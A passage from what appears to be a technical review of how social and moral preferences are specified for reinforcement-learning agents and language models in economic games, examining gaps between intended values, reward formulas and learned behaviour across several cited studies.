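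Much of the gain in equality may arise because the agents rarely act on their SVO. If an agent reaches its goal half the time, independently of earlier rounds, it spends equal time at each of the five emotional levels and follows its SVO in 40% of its decisions. If it succeeds more often or less often, the share is lower. In the remaining decisions, selfish and altruistic agents use the same two emotional rules, so their scores necessarily move closer together.

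The emotional rules also contain a small specification gap, because the formulas Collins and colleagues give are the opposite of the rules they describe. In their description, a happy agent proposes the trade with the smallest difference in scores, and an unhappy agent proposes the one with the largest. In the formulas, the happy agent minimises $1/(1+|d|)$, where $d$ is the difference in scores, and this expression is smallest when the difference is largest. This may only be a slip in the paper, but a program that followed the printed formulas would make agents propose their most unequal trades after a run of success.

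## Simulations with moral rules as rewards

Inequity aversion and social value orientation both concern how rewards are divided, but a moral rule can concern what an agent does, regardless of what anyone receives. In *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) built rewards of both kinds from three traditions in moral philosophy. Utilitarianism judges an act by the total good it produces, deontology by whether it respects a duty, and virtue ethics by the character it expresses.

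The moral agents in these simulations learn only from the moral reward. Game points affect that reward only if its formula includes them, so the incentive of a higher payoff cannot explain why a kindness agent acts unkindly.

### Five moral rewards in one round

Write $r_i$ for the agent's game reward in a round and $r_j$ for its partner's. The utilitarian agent receives the total, $r_i + r_j$. The deontological agent loses 5 points if it defects when its partner cooperated in the previous round, and otherwise receives 0. The kindness agent receives 5 points whenever it cooperates and 0 when it defects. The equality agent receives

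$$1 - \frac{|r_i - r_j|}{r_i + r_j},$$

which is 1 when both players earn the same and 0 when one of them earns everything. A mixed agent receives the average of the equality reward and a kindness reward scaled down to 1.

The table shows their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with A's moral reward for each outcome (original calculations).

| A's move, B's move | Game rewards (A, B) | Utilitarian | Deontological, if B cooperated last round | Equality | Kindness | Mixed |
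|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3, 3 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Cooperate, defect | 1, 4 | 5 | 0 | 0.4 | 5 | 0.7 |
| Defect, cooperate | 4, 1 | 5 | −5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Defect, defect | 2, 2 | 4 | −5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The utilitarian, kindness and mixed agents get a higher reward by cooperating, whatever B does. The deontological agent must cooperate if B cooperated last round, even if B defects this time. If B defected last round, both moves earn it 0, so either complies with the rule. The equality agent should match the move it expects from B, and it gets the same reward for mutual defection as for mutual cooperation.

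### What the agents learned in pairs

Tennant and colleagues trained these five types and a selfish agent in every possible pairing on three repeated games. The second game is the Volunteer's Dilemma, also called Chicken. Two cooperators get 4 each, two defectors get 1 each, and when a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 2. In the Stag Hunt, two cooperators get 5 each, two defectors get 2 each, and when a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 1.

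Both agents in a pair learned at the same time by Q-learning, which estimates how much reward each move will bring in the long run, given what happened in the previous round. They moved at random at first and did so less and less over 10,000 rounds. The table shows how often each outcome occurred at the end of 100 runs.

| Pair | Outcome | Prisoner's Dilemma | Volunteer's Dilemma | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
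| Any two utilitarian, deontological, kindness or mixed agents | Both cooperate | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One of these with a selfish agent | The selfish agent exploits it | 100% | 56–57% | At most 43% |
| Two equality agents | Both defect | 50% | 40% | 48% |
| An equality agent and a selfish agent | Both defect | 100% | At most 25% | 42% |
| Two selfish agents | Both defect | 100% | At most 25% | 36% |

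The utilitarian, deontological, kindness and mixed agents never exploited a partner in any of the games. They were as easy to exploit as the guilty agents in Cleanup, but their behaviour matched their specified rewards. A utilitarian agent, like the weighted-sum agent at 45°, is rewarded only for the players' total payoff, which rises from 4 to 5 when it cooperates with a defector instead of defecting. If the designer also wanted the agent to protect itself, the reward formula did not include that goal.

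The deontological rule allows an agent to defect against a partner that defects, but does not require it. Against a fixed partner that always defects, the deontological agent learned to defect in about half of the runs, while the utilitarian and kindness agents cooperated in all of them. Against a selfish learner in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the deontological agent cooperated every time. Both behaviours comply with the rule, so a designer could not predict from the rule which one training would produce.

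Two equality agents that both defect get 2 points each, instead of the 3 they would get if both cooperated. The designer presumably wanted equality at the higher payoff, but the formula, like the equality score for groups, ignores how many points the agents get. Equality agents also ended up in mutual defection in half of their runs against Tit for Tat, a fixed strategy that copies its partner's last move and would have kept cooperating as long as they did.

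### Unfinished learning

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, equality agents also exploited the more cooperative moral agents in 15–20% of runs. Here they did break their own rule, because exploiting a cooperator earns them a reward of 0.4, while cooperating would earn 1. In the last 20 moves against utilitarian agents, equality agents always defected in 9% of runs and alternated between cooperating and defecting in 11%. When Tennant and colleagues extended training to 50,000 rounds, the equality agents learned to cooperate with these partners in every run.

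The formula may explain why the equality agents were slow. Against a partner that moves at random, as all the learners did at first, cooperating and defecting both earn an equality agent 0.7 on average, so it can't learn from the early rounds which move is better. By the time its partner has become predictable, it is hardly experimenting. After 10,000 rounds, the equality agents had produced less equality than any other moral agents.

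The same problem probably affects the selfish agents' results. In both the Volunteer's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, either move earns a selfish agent 3 points on average against a random partner. In the Stag Hunt, selfish agents exploited moral partners in up to 43% of runs, although this earned them 4 points a round and cooperating would have earned 5. They always learned to cooperate with a fixed partner that cooperated from the first round. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, where exploiting a cooperator earns more than cooperating, they always learned to exploit such a partner. The moral agents may therefore have partly escaped exploitation in that game because training was short.

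An agent may not learn to cooperate even when its reward makes cooperation the better move in every situation. Tennant and colleagues reran their Prisoner's Dilemma simulations with agents that made 5% of their moves at random throughout, instead of starting with entirely random moves. Pairs of utilitarian agents then ended up in each of the four possible outcomes about equally often. All four outcomes earn them between 4 and 6 points, so whichever move an agent tries first soon looks better than the one it has hardly tried. Deontological and kindness agents cooperated under either schedule. The right move earns them 5 points more than the wrong one, compared with 1 point more for utilitarian agents.

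### Mixing two virtues

The mixed agent behaved almost exactly like the kindness agent, even though kindness made up only half of its reward, because against a defector it gets 0.7 for cooperating and 0.5 for defecting. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting becomes the better response to a defector once equality has more than 62.5% of the weight. But the trained agents avoided exploitation only when equality had more than 80%, and they then behaved like pure equality agents. No weighting produced an agent that was both kind to cooperators and reliably protected itself.

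Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, object to combining values this way, arguing that adding several moral considerations into one number hides the trade-offs between them and makes the result depend on the scale of each part. They would keep the values as separate rewards and make the choice between them explicit. They propose this as a research programme and do not test it, but the mixed agent illustrates the problem, because in these games one value entirely determined its behaviour even though the weights were equal.

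### Populations that choose their partners

A follow-up, *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024), lets agents choose their partners instead of keeping them in fixed pairs. It uses the selfish agent, the four unmixed moral agents and four antisocial opposites. The anti-utilitarian agent tries to minimise the total payoff, the malicious deontological agent is rewarded for defecting against recent cooperators, the inequality agent seeks unequal payoffs, and the aggressive agent is rewarded whenever it defects.

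There were nine populations of 16 agents, one for each agent type, with eight agents of that type and one of each of the other eight. In each of 30,000 episodes, every agent saw the others' last moves, chose a partner and played one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma with it. Two cooperators got 3 each and two defectors got 1 each. If only one agent defected, it got 4 and the other got nothing. Each agent trained one neural network to choose partners and another to play, and both learned from the same moral reward. The results are averages over 20 runs.

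Populations with a utilitarian or kindness majority reached about 70% cooperation, and those with a deontological majority reached 60%. Cooperation was lower in populations with an equality majority and lowest in those with an anti-utilitarian majority.

Most types behaved much the same in every population. Utilitarian, deontological and kindness agents, for example, ended up cooperating almost always. Equality and inequality agents cooperated to very different degrees, because the move their formulas reward depends on what the partner does. The population with an equality majority had the most equal payoffs of the nine, but its average equality score stayed below 0.7, and mutual defection contributed as much to that score as mutual cooperation did.

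Selfish agents' behaviour also depended on the other agents in the population. They nearly always defected in most populations, and among utilitarians their cooperation fell to 10%, but among equality agents they cooperated almost 40% of the time. Tennant and colleagues attribute this to the equality agents, which cooperated about 40% of the time themselves. An equality agent tries to match its partner and can see that partner's last move, so a selfish agent that defects may get defection in return. Utilitarian and kindness agents give it no such reason to cooperate. If this explanation is right, the equality rule was the best at getting selfish agents to cooperate, even though it was the least reliable at producing cooperation in its own agents.

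### Choosing defectors to keep a rule

The deontological agents learned to cooperate almost perfectly early in training. They also learned to choose anti-utilitarian and aggressive partners, which repeatedly exploited them. The deontological agents earned fewer game points than any other type, and the aggressors in their population did especially well.

This follows from the rule, under which a deontological agent loses points only by defecting against a partner that has just cooperated. The agents made 5% of their moves at random, and about half of those were defections. Even a fully trained agent therefore loses an average of $0.025 \times 5 = 0.125$ points per round with a recent cooperator. It can't lose points with a recent defector, so the safest choice is to avoid recent cooperators.

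These agents had high moral rewards and hardly ever broke their norm, so there is no behaviour gap here. The designer wrote a rule for how to treat a partner, but training also applied it to the choice of partner, where it rewards the opposite of what the designer would want. Under the other formulas, a utilitarian agent that cooperates gets 6 with a cooperator and 4 with a defector, so it should seek out cooperators, while a kindness agent gets 5 with either and has no reason to prefer one. In the earlier study, which used fixed pairs, all three rules produced the same behaviour in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

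Choosing partners by their last move can also reward agents that only appear cooperative. Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, point out that an agent could cooperate occasionally to attract a cooperative partner and then exploit it. Something like this may have happened in the mixed populations. The malicious deontological agents never came to defect every time, and Tennant and colleagues suggest that they sometimes cooperated because this got them chosen more often.

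### Cooperation without a social preference

Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) prove in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* that, in a simple model, partner choice can make even selfish learners cooperate. Each agent cooperates with a probability that stays fixed during an episode, then adjusts it in the direction that would have earned it more. A partner's cooperation is worth $b$ to an agent, and defecting always earns the agent an extra $c$. Two agents stay together for the next round only if both cooperated. Otherwise, each draws a new partner at random.

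Suppose half the population always cooperates, half always defects, and an episode has two rounds. An agent that defects in the first round has a 50% chance of meeting a cooperator in the second. If it cooperates, it has a 50% chance of meeting a cooperator and keeping it, and otherwise it draws again, so its chance of having a cooperator in the second round is 75%. The gain of 0.25 equals the variance of the cooperation probabilities in the population. In general, the advantage of cooperating over the two rounds is

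$$b \times \text{variance} - 2c.$$

The variance of a probability cannot exceed 0.25, so cooperation can spread only if $b$ is more than eight times $c$. (Russell and colleagues state the looser condition $b > 4c$, but their formula implies the stricter one.) Longer episodes make the condition easier to meet. If all agents cooperate with the same probability, the variance is zero, a familiar partner is no better than a new one, and all agents drift towards defection. They also drift towards defection if pairs always stay together or always separate. Cooperation never becomes complete, because it benefits an agent only while the agents still differ.

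A rule that keeps pairs together only if both defected has the same effect over two rounds, since an agent that defects risks being stuck with a defector. Differences in learning speed also help, making selfish learners less likely to end in permanent defection in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026).

Cooperation can therefore come from how agents are matched, as well as from a social preference or the threat of retaliation. Training selfish agents under the same matching rule would help separate these explanations.

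### Preferences that evolve

In all these simulations, the moral rule stays fixed while behaviour changes. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (2018), Wang, Hughes and colleagues let the preference change too. In Cleanup and Harvest, each agent's reward was its game reward plus a social term that a small neural network calculated from all five players' recent or expected rewards. The agents learned their policies during play, and over a longer period an evolutionary process copied and altered the networks that had done best.

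The selection criterion determines which preferences survive. Suppose a preference for cleaning costs an agent 10 apples and gives each of the other four 15. In a mixed group, an agent with the preference falls behind the rest, so selection by individual return removes the preference. If all five agents have it, each gives up 10 apples and gains 60 from the others. Wang and colleagues therefore gave all five players in an episode the same reward network and selected these networks by the group's total return, but still selected policies by individual return. They report that this solved both dilemmas without a hand-written social preference.

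They also tried grouping cooperative agents together. They measured cooperativeness in Cleanup by how often an agent cleaned, and in Harvest by how far its return fell below the group's average. As with reward angles, a low return in Harvest can reflect a lack of skill rather than concern for others, so selection could favour incompetence as well as restraint.

When social preferences evolve, the designer specifies the selection criterion rather than the preferences themselves. Selecting by the group's total return still ignores how the apples are divided. Under selection by individual returns, even a carefully chosen initial preference is likely to disappear if it lowers the returns of the agents that hold it.

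*Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons* (Stenseke, 2022) similarly specifies a goal and leaves the agents to learn the traits. The goal is a measure of eudaimonia, Aristotle's word for flourishing. The virtues are neural networks that map each situation to an action, and they are adjusted according to whether the action raised or lowered the agent's eudaimonia. Stenseke reports that the agents learned to handle cooperation problems in a shared-resource world. Tennant and colleagues instead specify the kind act itself and leave training to find it, so their kindness agent can be checked against the formula at every move. Stenseke's agents can't be checked this way because the design sets no target level of generosity or courage.

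### How much a two-move game can decide

These games arguably make morality too easy. Cooperation is a single action, and a kindness agent that gets 5 points for choosing it has learned only which action is rewarded. In Cleanup, no action is kind in itself, and an agent must learn that walking to the river will feed others later. Tennant and colleagues acknowledge that their agents implement very simplified ethics. Their games also don't distinguish between very different moral rules, since utilitarian, deontological and kindness agents all cooperated with one another every time.

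The simplicity of these rules does make breaches easier to identify. An agent breaks the deontological rule whenever it defects after its partner has cooperated, so one can count every breach in a record of the moves. One can likewise tell that the deontological agents who chose aggressors were obeying their rule and that the equality agents who exploited utilitarians were breaking theirs. The inequity-averse agents that stopped harvesting in larger games were much harder to diagnose. Clear definitions also make the rewards easier to apply in other settings, and researchers have since used rewards of this kind to train language models.

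The failures are more informative than the successes. If a formula gives equally low payoffs the same reward as equally high ones when there are only two moves, it will still do so in a larger world. A kindness agent's perfect record gives little reason to expect it to act kindly where nobody has labelled the kind action. The exact percentages are the least likely to carry over, since some changed with the length of training alone.

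Another limitation is that Tennant and colleagues did not test agents with new partners after training. In the pair experiments, they judged each agent with the partner it had learned with, and in the populations, the agents kept learning throughout. Their results therefore show that a kindness agent learns to cooperate whatever partners it has, but not how an equality agent that had settled into mutual defection would treat a new partner that cooperates. Ghasemi and Crowley propose testing whether a moral disposition lasts when an agent gets new partners or different incentives.

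## Experiments with language models told what to value

Researchers test a persona instruction by putting it at the start of a language model's prompt, describing a game played for money, and comparing the model's choices with what the stated preference implies. A word such as "selfless" doesn't specify an amount, so researchers have to decide how much money a selfless agent would keep before they can judge whether a model kept too much.

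### The dictator and ultimatum games

In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money between itself and a second player, who has to accept. In the ultimatum game, the first player (the proposer) offers a split and the second (the responder) can reject it, in which case both get nothing. A responder that cares only about money should accept any positive amount, but people often reject low offers.

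The dictator game is the cleaner test of a preference, because the other player can't act and the dictator's beliefs about it don't matter. The formulas for social preferences also make different predictions in it. Suppose the dictator has $4 to divide. Under the weighted sum, an agent with an SVO below 45° keeps everything, an agent above 45° gives everything away, and an agent at exactly 45° is indifferent between all divisions. An inequity-averse agent gives away $2 if its guilt weight β is above 0.5 and nothing if β is lower. (These predictions, and the other calculations marked as original below, come from the published formulas and figures.)

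In the ultimatum game, a proposer's offer also depends on what it thinks the responder will accept. Even a completely selfish proposer should offer half if it expects the responder to reject anything less.

### The first personas

The economist John Horton ran one of the first tests, which Phelps and Russell (2024) describe in *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*. He told models from the GPT-3 family that they cared only about fairness, only about the players' total payoff, or only about their own payoff. The models then played the dictator, choosing between two divisions at a time from an earlier experiment with people. In one pair, the dictator could keep 600 units and leave the other player 300, or keep 500 and leave them 700.

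The self-interested persona implies choosing the first division. The other two both imply choosing the second, which has a higher total (1,200 against 900) and a smaller difference (200 against 300), so choosing it doesn't show whether a model is following fairness or efficiency. The personas had the expected effects in newer versions of GPT-3 but made no difference to the choices in older versions.

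In another early experiment, Guo asked GPT-3.5 agents to pursue profit, think strategically and, in one condition, have "social preferences", without saying which. Phelps and Russell report that agents given this extra instruction cooperated more in the Prisoner's Dilemma, especially after a round in which they had exploited a cooperating partner. That looks like a dislike of earning more than their partner, but Guo had not specified such a preference, so the result can't show whether the agents' behaviour matched what they were told to value.

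### Five stances in a single decision

Phelps and Russell tested GPT-3.5 with three persona texts for each of four stances: altruistic (for example, "a selfless philanthropist"), cooperative, selfish and competitive. A control group got a neutral text or none. They combined each text with 30 random variations in presentation, such as capitalization, the names of the options and their order. The resulting 450 simulated participants played a dictator game and a six-round Prisoner's Dilemma on three versions of the model.

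| Stance | Dictator game, average share given away | Prisoner's Dilemma, average cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 44% | 67% |
| Cooperative | 38% | 62% |
| Control | 18% | 56% |
| Selfish | 5% | 41% |
| Competitive | 3% | 34% |

In the dictator game, selfish and competitive participants gave almost nothing, as their instructions imply. Most altruistic participants gave exactly half, and as a group they did not give significantly more than the cooperative ones. Preferring the other player's welfare to one's own would mean giving away everything, so the instruction to be "selfless" produced much the same behavior as an instruction to be "fair" would.

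The prompt may have caused this. After the persona text, Phelps and Russell told every participant that "the object is to earn money for yourself", and then asked it to act consistently with its role. An altruist that gives away half may have been compromising between the two instructions. This would be a specification gap, and the experiment cannot distinguish it from a failure to follow the persona.

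### Six rounds against fixed partners

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player got $5 if both cooperated and $3 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got $7 and the other player got nothing. The partner followed one of four fixed rules: always cooperate, always defect, tit for tat starting with cooperation, or tit for tat starting with defection.

Phelps and Russell report the effects of partners mainly as odds ratios. The table converts these into cooperation rates for a typical participant on the June 2023 version of the model (original calculations). The figures in brackets are the rates each instruction implies on one reasonable reading, in which altruists always cooperate, cooperative participants play tit for tat, competitive ones always defect, and selfish ones earn as much as they can from a partner whose rule they know.

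| Stance | Partner always defects | Tit for tat, defects first | Tit for tat, cooperates first | Partner always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 49% (100%) | 52% (100%) | 85% (100%) | 83% (100%) |
| Cooperative | 38% (17%) | 40% (50%) | 81% (100%) | 80% (100%) |
| Control | 38% | 41% | 69% | 66% |
| Selfish | 23% (0%) | 26% (83%) | 46% (83%) | 35% (0%) |
| Competitive | 21% (0%) | 24% (0%) | 38% (0%) | 23% (0%) |

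The cooperative row assumes the same starting level as the control group, since Phelps and Russell found no significant difference between the two.

Altruists cooperated much less with defectors than with cooperators, although their instructions placed no conditions on kindness. Cooperative participants responded to their partners less precisely than tit for tat would. They cooperated about equally often with a partner that always defected and with one that defected first but would then have returned their cooperation.

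The selfish row shows why averages over partners can mislead. Against tit for tat, a selfish player does best by cooperating for five rounds and defecting in the last. If the partner cooperates first, this earns $32, compared with $22 for constant defection. Against the two unconditional partners, a selfish player should never cooperate. The best cooperation rate, averaged over all four partners, is therefore 42%. Selfish participants averaged 41%, but they cooperated far too little with the two tit-for-tat partners and far too much with the two unconditional ones.

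A participant does not know its partner's rule at the start, so the brackets are a demanding standard. This uncertainty is also the main reason the single decision in the dictator game tracked the instructions better. "Selfish" implies one choice in that game, but over six rounds it can imply cooperation or defection, depending on what the participant believes about its partner and how far ahead it plans. The persona texts also did not cover how to treat a partner that defects, so the model had to fill in that part of the preference.

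### Layout, cover stories and model versions

Participants with the same stance differed a good deal from one another. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if the typical participant cooperated half the time, one a standard deviation above it would cooperate 73% of the time, and one a standard deviation below it 27% (original calculation). Some of this variation comes from the three persona texts, and the rest from details unrelated to values, such as capital letters and option names.

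By the same measure, the instructions had a stronger effect in the dictator game than in the Prisoner's Dilemma. On the June 2023 version, the gap between altruistic and competitive participants in the dictator game was about 4.4 times the standard deviation among participants with the same stance. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it was 1.3 to 2.8 times, depending on the partner. A designer who tested a persona with one layout would therefore have learned a fair amount about its effect on single decisions but less about its effect on repeated play.

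The story used to frame a game can also act as an instruction. In an experiment by Lorè and colleagues that Phelps and Russell describe, GPT-4 cooperated at close to the maximum rate in a Prisoner's Dilemma between friends. It hardly cooperated when the same game was between business rivals, industry leaders or colleagues competing for a promotion. A designer who adds a persona to such a story gives the model two instructions about what to prefer, and they may conflict.

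Behaviour also changed when OpenAI updated the model, even though the persona texts stayed the same. On the November 2023 version, altruists cooperated at least 75% of the time whatever their partner did, much closer to the unconditional kindness that Phelps and Russell had expected. Selfish participants no longer responded significantly to their partners. A designer who had checked the personas in June would therefore have had to check them again.

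### Greedy, fair and selfless bargainers

Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, paired language-model agents with each other instead of with fixed partners. They told each agent to be greedy, fair or selfless, then ran 2,700 ultimatum games on six models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3. Each pair had $10 to divide. If the responder rejected an offer, the proposer could make another, but both got nothing if they hadn't agreed by the end of the fifth round.

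Yadav and colleagues defined each word as a range of dollar amounts. A greedy proposer should open by keeping at least $7, a fair one $5, and a selfless one at most $3. Greedy responders should accept only if they get at least $6, fair ones $5, and selfless ones at most $4. Yadav and colleagues based the ranges on experiments with people but call them heuristic. Researchers have rarely studied truly selfless play, so the selfless range is the reverse of the greedy one.

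Before every move, an agent also chose a label for its strategy, such as proposing "greedily" or "generously". The labels for opening offers matched the instruction in 896 of 899 games for greedy agents, 848 of 900 for fair ones and 740 of 899 for selfless ones. The first published version of the paper reported that greedy proposers came closer to their norm when they departed from greedy strategies. Yadav and colleagues withdrew that finding in October 2026 because their code had compared the agents with combinations of instruction and strategy that never occurred.

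Greedy proposers settled for 60–64% of the money on average, less than the 70% their norm requires. Yadav and colleagues conclude that the agents choose the right strategy but carry it out too weakly. The researchers suspect that training models to be cooperative moderates both greed and selflessness.

### Does cooperative training hold greedy agents back?

If training made greedy agents too kind, their opening offers should be too generous, even before the partner has done anything. But the 70% norm applies to opening offers, while 60–64% is what the proposers ended with after responders had rejected some of their offers.

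The corrected analysis suggests that the greedy agents' opening offers were greedy enough to meet the norm. The agents labelled only three of these offers "fair", and those three were $1.93 further from the norm than the offers labelled "greedy" and $2.00 further than those labelled "very greedy". An even split is exactly $2 from the norm. If the three "fair" offers were even splits, the "greedy" offers were about 7 cents from the norm on average and the "very greedy" offers matched it (original calculation).

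Another analysis in the paper seems to contradict this, because it puts greedy proposers' openings 62 cents further from their norm than fair proposers' openings, but that figure may come from the way the analysis measures distance. As a check, Yadav and colleagues widened the norm for fair proposers from exactly 50% to anything between 30% and 70%. This should have moved fair proposers closer to their norm, or at least no further from it. Instead, greedy proposers went from 62 cents further from their norm than fair proposers to $1.20 closer. That would happen if the analysis measured each offer's distance from the edge of its range, even for offers inside the range. A greedy proposer that kept $8 would then count as $1 off, although $8 satisfies the norm.

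The evidence for a behaviour gap is better for selfless agents. By the same reasoning, their "very generous" openings met the norm, but their "generous" ones kept about $4, which is $1 more than the norm allows. This pull towards an even split could come from cooperative training, from the text the models first learned from, or from a milder reading of "selfless" than the one Yadav and colleagues chose. Deciding between these explanations would require running the same games on models before and after cooperative training. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that they did not do this, so their explanation remains a guess.

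### Newer models and different partners

Yadav and colleagues later repeated the greedy and selfless conditions on four newer models: Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 nano. They report that greedy agents again fell short, and that Claude Opus 4.8 proposed even splits to fair and greedy responders. The study's scores for opening offers suggest a different explanation, because greedy proposers met their norm in every condition on all four models. The table shows the average shares greedy proposers received when they were not told to reason before moving, counting only games that ended in agreement.

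| Model | Fair responder | Greedy responder | Selfless responder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50% after 5.0 rounds | 50% after 5.0 rounds | 90% after 1.0 round |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% after 4.9 rounds | 50% after 5.0 rounds | 85% after 1.4 rounds |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 74% after 2.9 rounds | 83% after 2.6 rounds | 67% after 3.5 rounds |

Claude Opus 4.8 opened with a greedy offer, was rejected four times, and agreed to an even split in the last round, when another rejection would have left both agents with nothing. A greedy agent should do this if it believes its partner will refuse less than half. Under the same instruction, it immediately got 90% from a selfless partner. The even splits are therefore weak evidence of a behaviour gap in the proposer, and the final division reveals little about either agent's preference.

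The selfless agents produced a clearer failure, at the level of the group. When both Gemini 2.5 Pro agents were selfless and did not reason first, they reached agreement in only 5 of 10 games. The responders rejected offers that would have given them about $9.30 on average, as their norm requires, and half the pairs lost the whole $10. Pairs of Claude Opus 4.8 agents in the same condition went through all five rounds before the responder took everything. Like the altruists who left their apples unpicked, agents that each insist on the other's gain can both end up with nothing, so an outcome gap can occur without a behaviour gap.

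GPT-5.4 nano had more basic problems. Without reasoning, its selfless proposers kept well over $3 on average in their opening offers and reached agreement with fair or greedy responders in only 3 of 10 games.

The way an agent reasons can also change the result. Some agents had to state their own and their partner's beliefs, desires and intentions before moving, a form of theory of mind. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, this cut a greedy proposer's share against a selfless responder from 85% to 55%. The share fell because selfless responders now rejected low offers that their instructions implied they should accept; the proposers' opening offers met the norm either way. In the main experiment, Yadav and colleagues first found that such reasoning brought agents closer to their norms, but when they accounted for similarities between games played under identical conditions, most of these effects lost statistical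 significance. The effects of the greedy, fair and selfless instructions mostly remained significant under the same check.

The newer results support the older findings that a persona instruction strongly affects a model's first move and that later play depends heavily on the partner. GPT-3.5's sensitivity to layout may not carry over, since Yadav and colleagues report that the prompt template made no significant difference. However, the follow-up had only ten games per condition, all with the same stake and five-round limit.

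### An orientation that shifts during play

Persona instructions usually stay the same throughout a game, but in *Beyond Self-Interest*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents' preferences change within limits. In simulated schools, workplaces and families, their Autonomous Social Value-Oriented (ASVO) agents choose activities such as discussing a document with a colleague. Each agent starts with one of four persona texts (altruistic, prosocial, individualistic or competitive) and an expected range for its social value orientation (SVO).

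The agent has eight desires, including comfort, recognition and a sense of achievement, which the language model rates from 0 to 10. The model also estimates how satisfied the other agents are. From these ratings, the program computes a satisfaction score $S$ for the agent and for the others,

$$S = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=1}^{8}\left(D_k^{\text{current}} - D_k^{\text{expected}}\right) + \delta, \qquad \theta = \arctan\left(\frac{S_{\text{other}}}{S_{\text{self}}}\right),$$

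where $D_k$ is the rating of desire $k$, each difference can be at most 4 points in either direction, and δ is a constant that keeps $S$ positive. The angle θ is the agent's current SVO. If it leaves the expected range, the program changes the next prompt to steer the agent back, for instance by adding that it should also consider itself. Among the activities the model then proposes, the agent should pick the one that best satisfies its own desires while keeping the angle in range.

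This angle measures how satisfied everyone seems to be, not how much the agent cares about others. Suppose δ is 5, an agent's desires are on average 2 points below their expected levels, and its colleagues' are 2 points above. The scores are 3 and 7, and the angle is about 67°, so a dissatisfied agent with satisfied colleagues looks altruistic even if it has done nothing for them. If δ is 10, the same situation gives 56°, and no situation can produce an angle outside the range from 23° to 67° (original calculations). The formula also cannot produce a negative angle, which is how the weighted sum represents an agent that will accept a loss to make others worse off. A competitive agent's range must therefore consist of positive angles, which a selfish agent could also reach.

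Even an angle that stays in range would show only that the agent meets its target according to the model's own estimates, which could be wrong. The inequity-averse agents that estimated each other's rewards had the same weakness when apples were worth more to some agents than to others. In Cleanup, researchers could compare the estimates with the apples each agent had eaten, but a conversation in a simulated office produces no such record.

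Lin and colleagues report that ASVO agents behave more naturally and more like people than agents built with earlier methods. A second language model, described in the appendix of *Beyond Self-Interest* (2026), judges both qualities by rating each action from 1 to 5, knowing the agent's personality type. Human-likeness here means resembling a real person of that type, so the rating partly reflects the instruction. But helping a classmate, which gets a 5 for an altruist in the judge's own example, would also be natural for a prosocial student or for a selfish one who wants a favour later. High ratings therefore show that the behaviour is believable for the persona, but not whether the agent weighs others' interests as its SVO range specifies.

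A language model may also judge this poorly. When Yadav and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether responders' reasoning matched their assigned greed, fairness or selflessness, its answers barely correlated with those of human raters (0.03). The three human raters, who also co-wrote the paper, agreed well on whether an agent's move followed from its reasoning but poorly on whether the reasoning fitted the assigned word.

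## Experiments with language models trained on a social preference

Unlike a persona instruction, fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrow task, changes the language model's parameters, so the preference should last without a reminder in the prompt. In supervised fine-tuning, designers calculate which choices a utility function implies in many games and train the model to reproduce those answers. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model answers, a program scores the answer by a rule, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

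Either method can produce a model that gives the right answers for the wrong reason. A model that always cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma may do so because cooperating raises the total payoff, or only because it has learned that one answer earns reward. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by changing the payoffs, the names of the moves or the partner, provided that the preference and the habit would then lead to different choices.

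### Turning a utility function into training examples

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, used supervised fine-tuning to turn OpenAI's GPT-4o into two kinds of agent. *Homo economicus* maximises its own expected payoff. *Homo moralis*, a model from the economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull, also considers what it would earn if everyone acted as it does. In simplified notation, its utility is

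$$U(x) = (1-\kappa)\,\pi(x,\hat y) + \kappa\,\pi(x,x),$$

where $x$ is the agent's strategy, $\hat y$ is the strategy it expects from its partner, and $\pi(x,y)$ is its own expected payoff from playing $x$ against $y$. The weight κ was 0.5 for *homo moralis*, and a κ of 0 gives *homo economicus*. The partner's payoff doesn't appear in the formula, so *homo moralis* is not an altruist.

All the training examples came from a sequential Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. The agent is equally likely to play either role, so it needs a first move, a reply to cooperation and a reply to defection. Lu and colleagues assumed that partners behave as people did in an earlier experiment, cooperating 33% of the time when moving first, 28% in reply to cooperation and 11% in reply to defection.

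In one training example, each player gets 81 points if both cooperate and 38 if both defect. If only one player defects, that player gets 90 and the other gets 34. The table shows the agent's average payoff over the two roles (original calculations).

| Strategy | Against the expected partner | Against a copy of itself | Value to *homo moralis* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate first, return cooperation, punish defection | 49.7 | 81 | 65.3 |
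| Cooperate first, but always defect in reply | 51.2 | 62 | 56.6 |
| Always defect | 49.4 | 38 | 43.7 |

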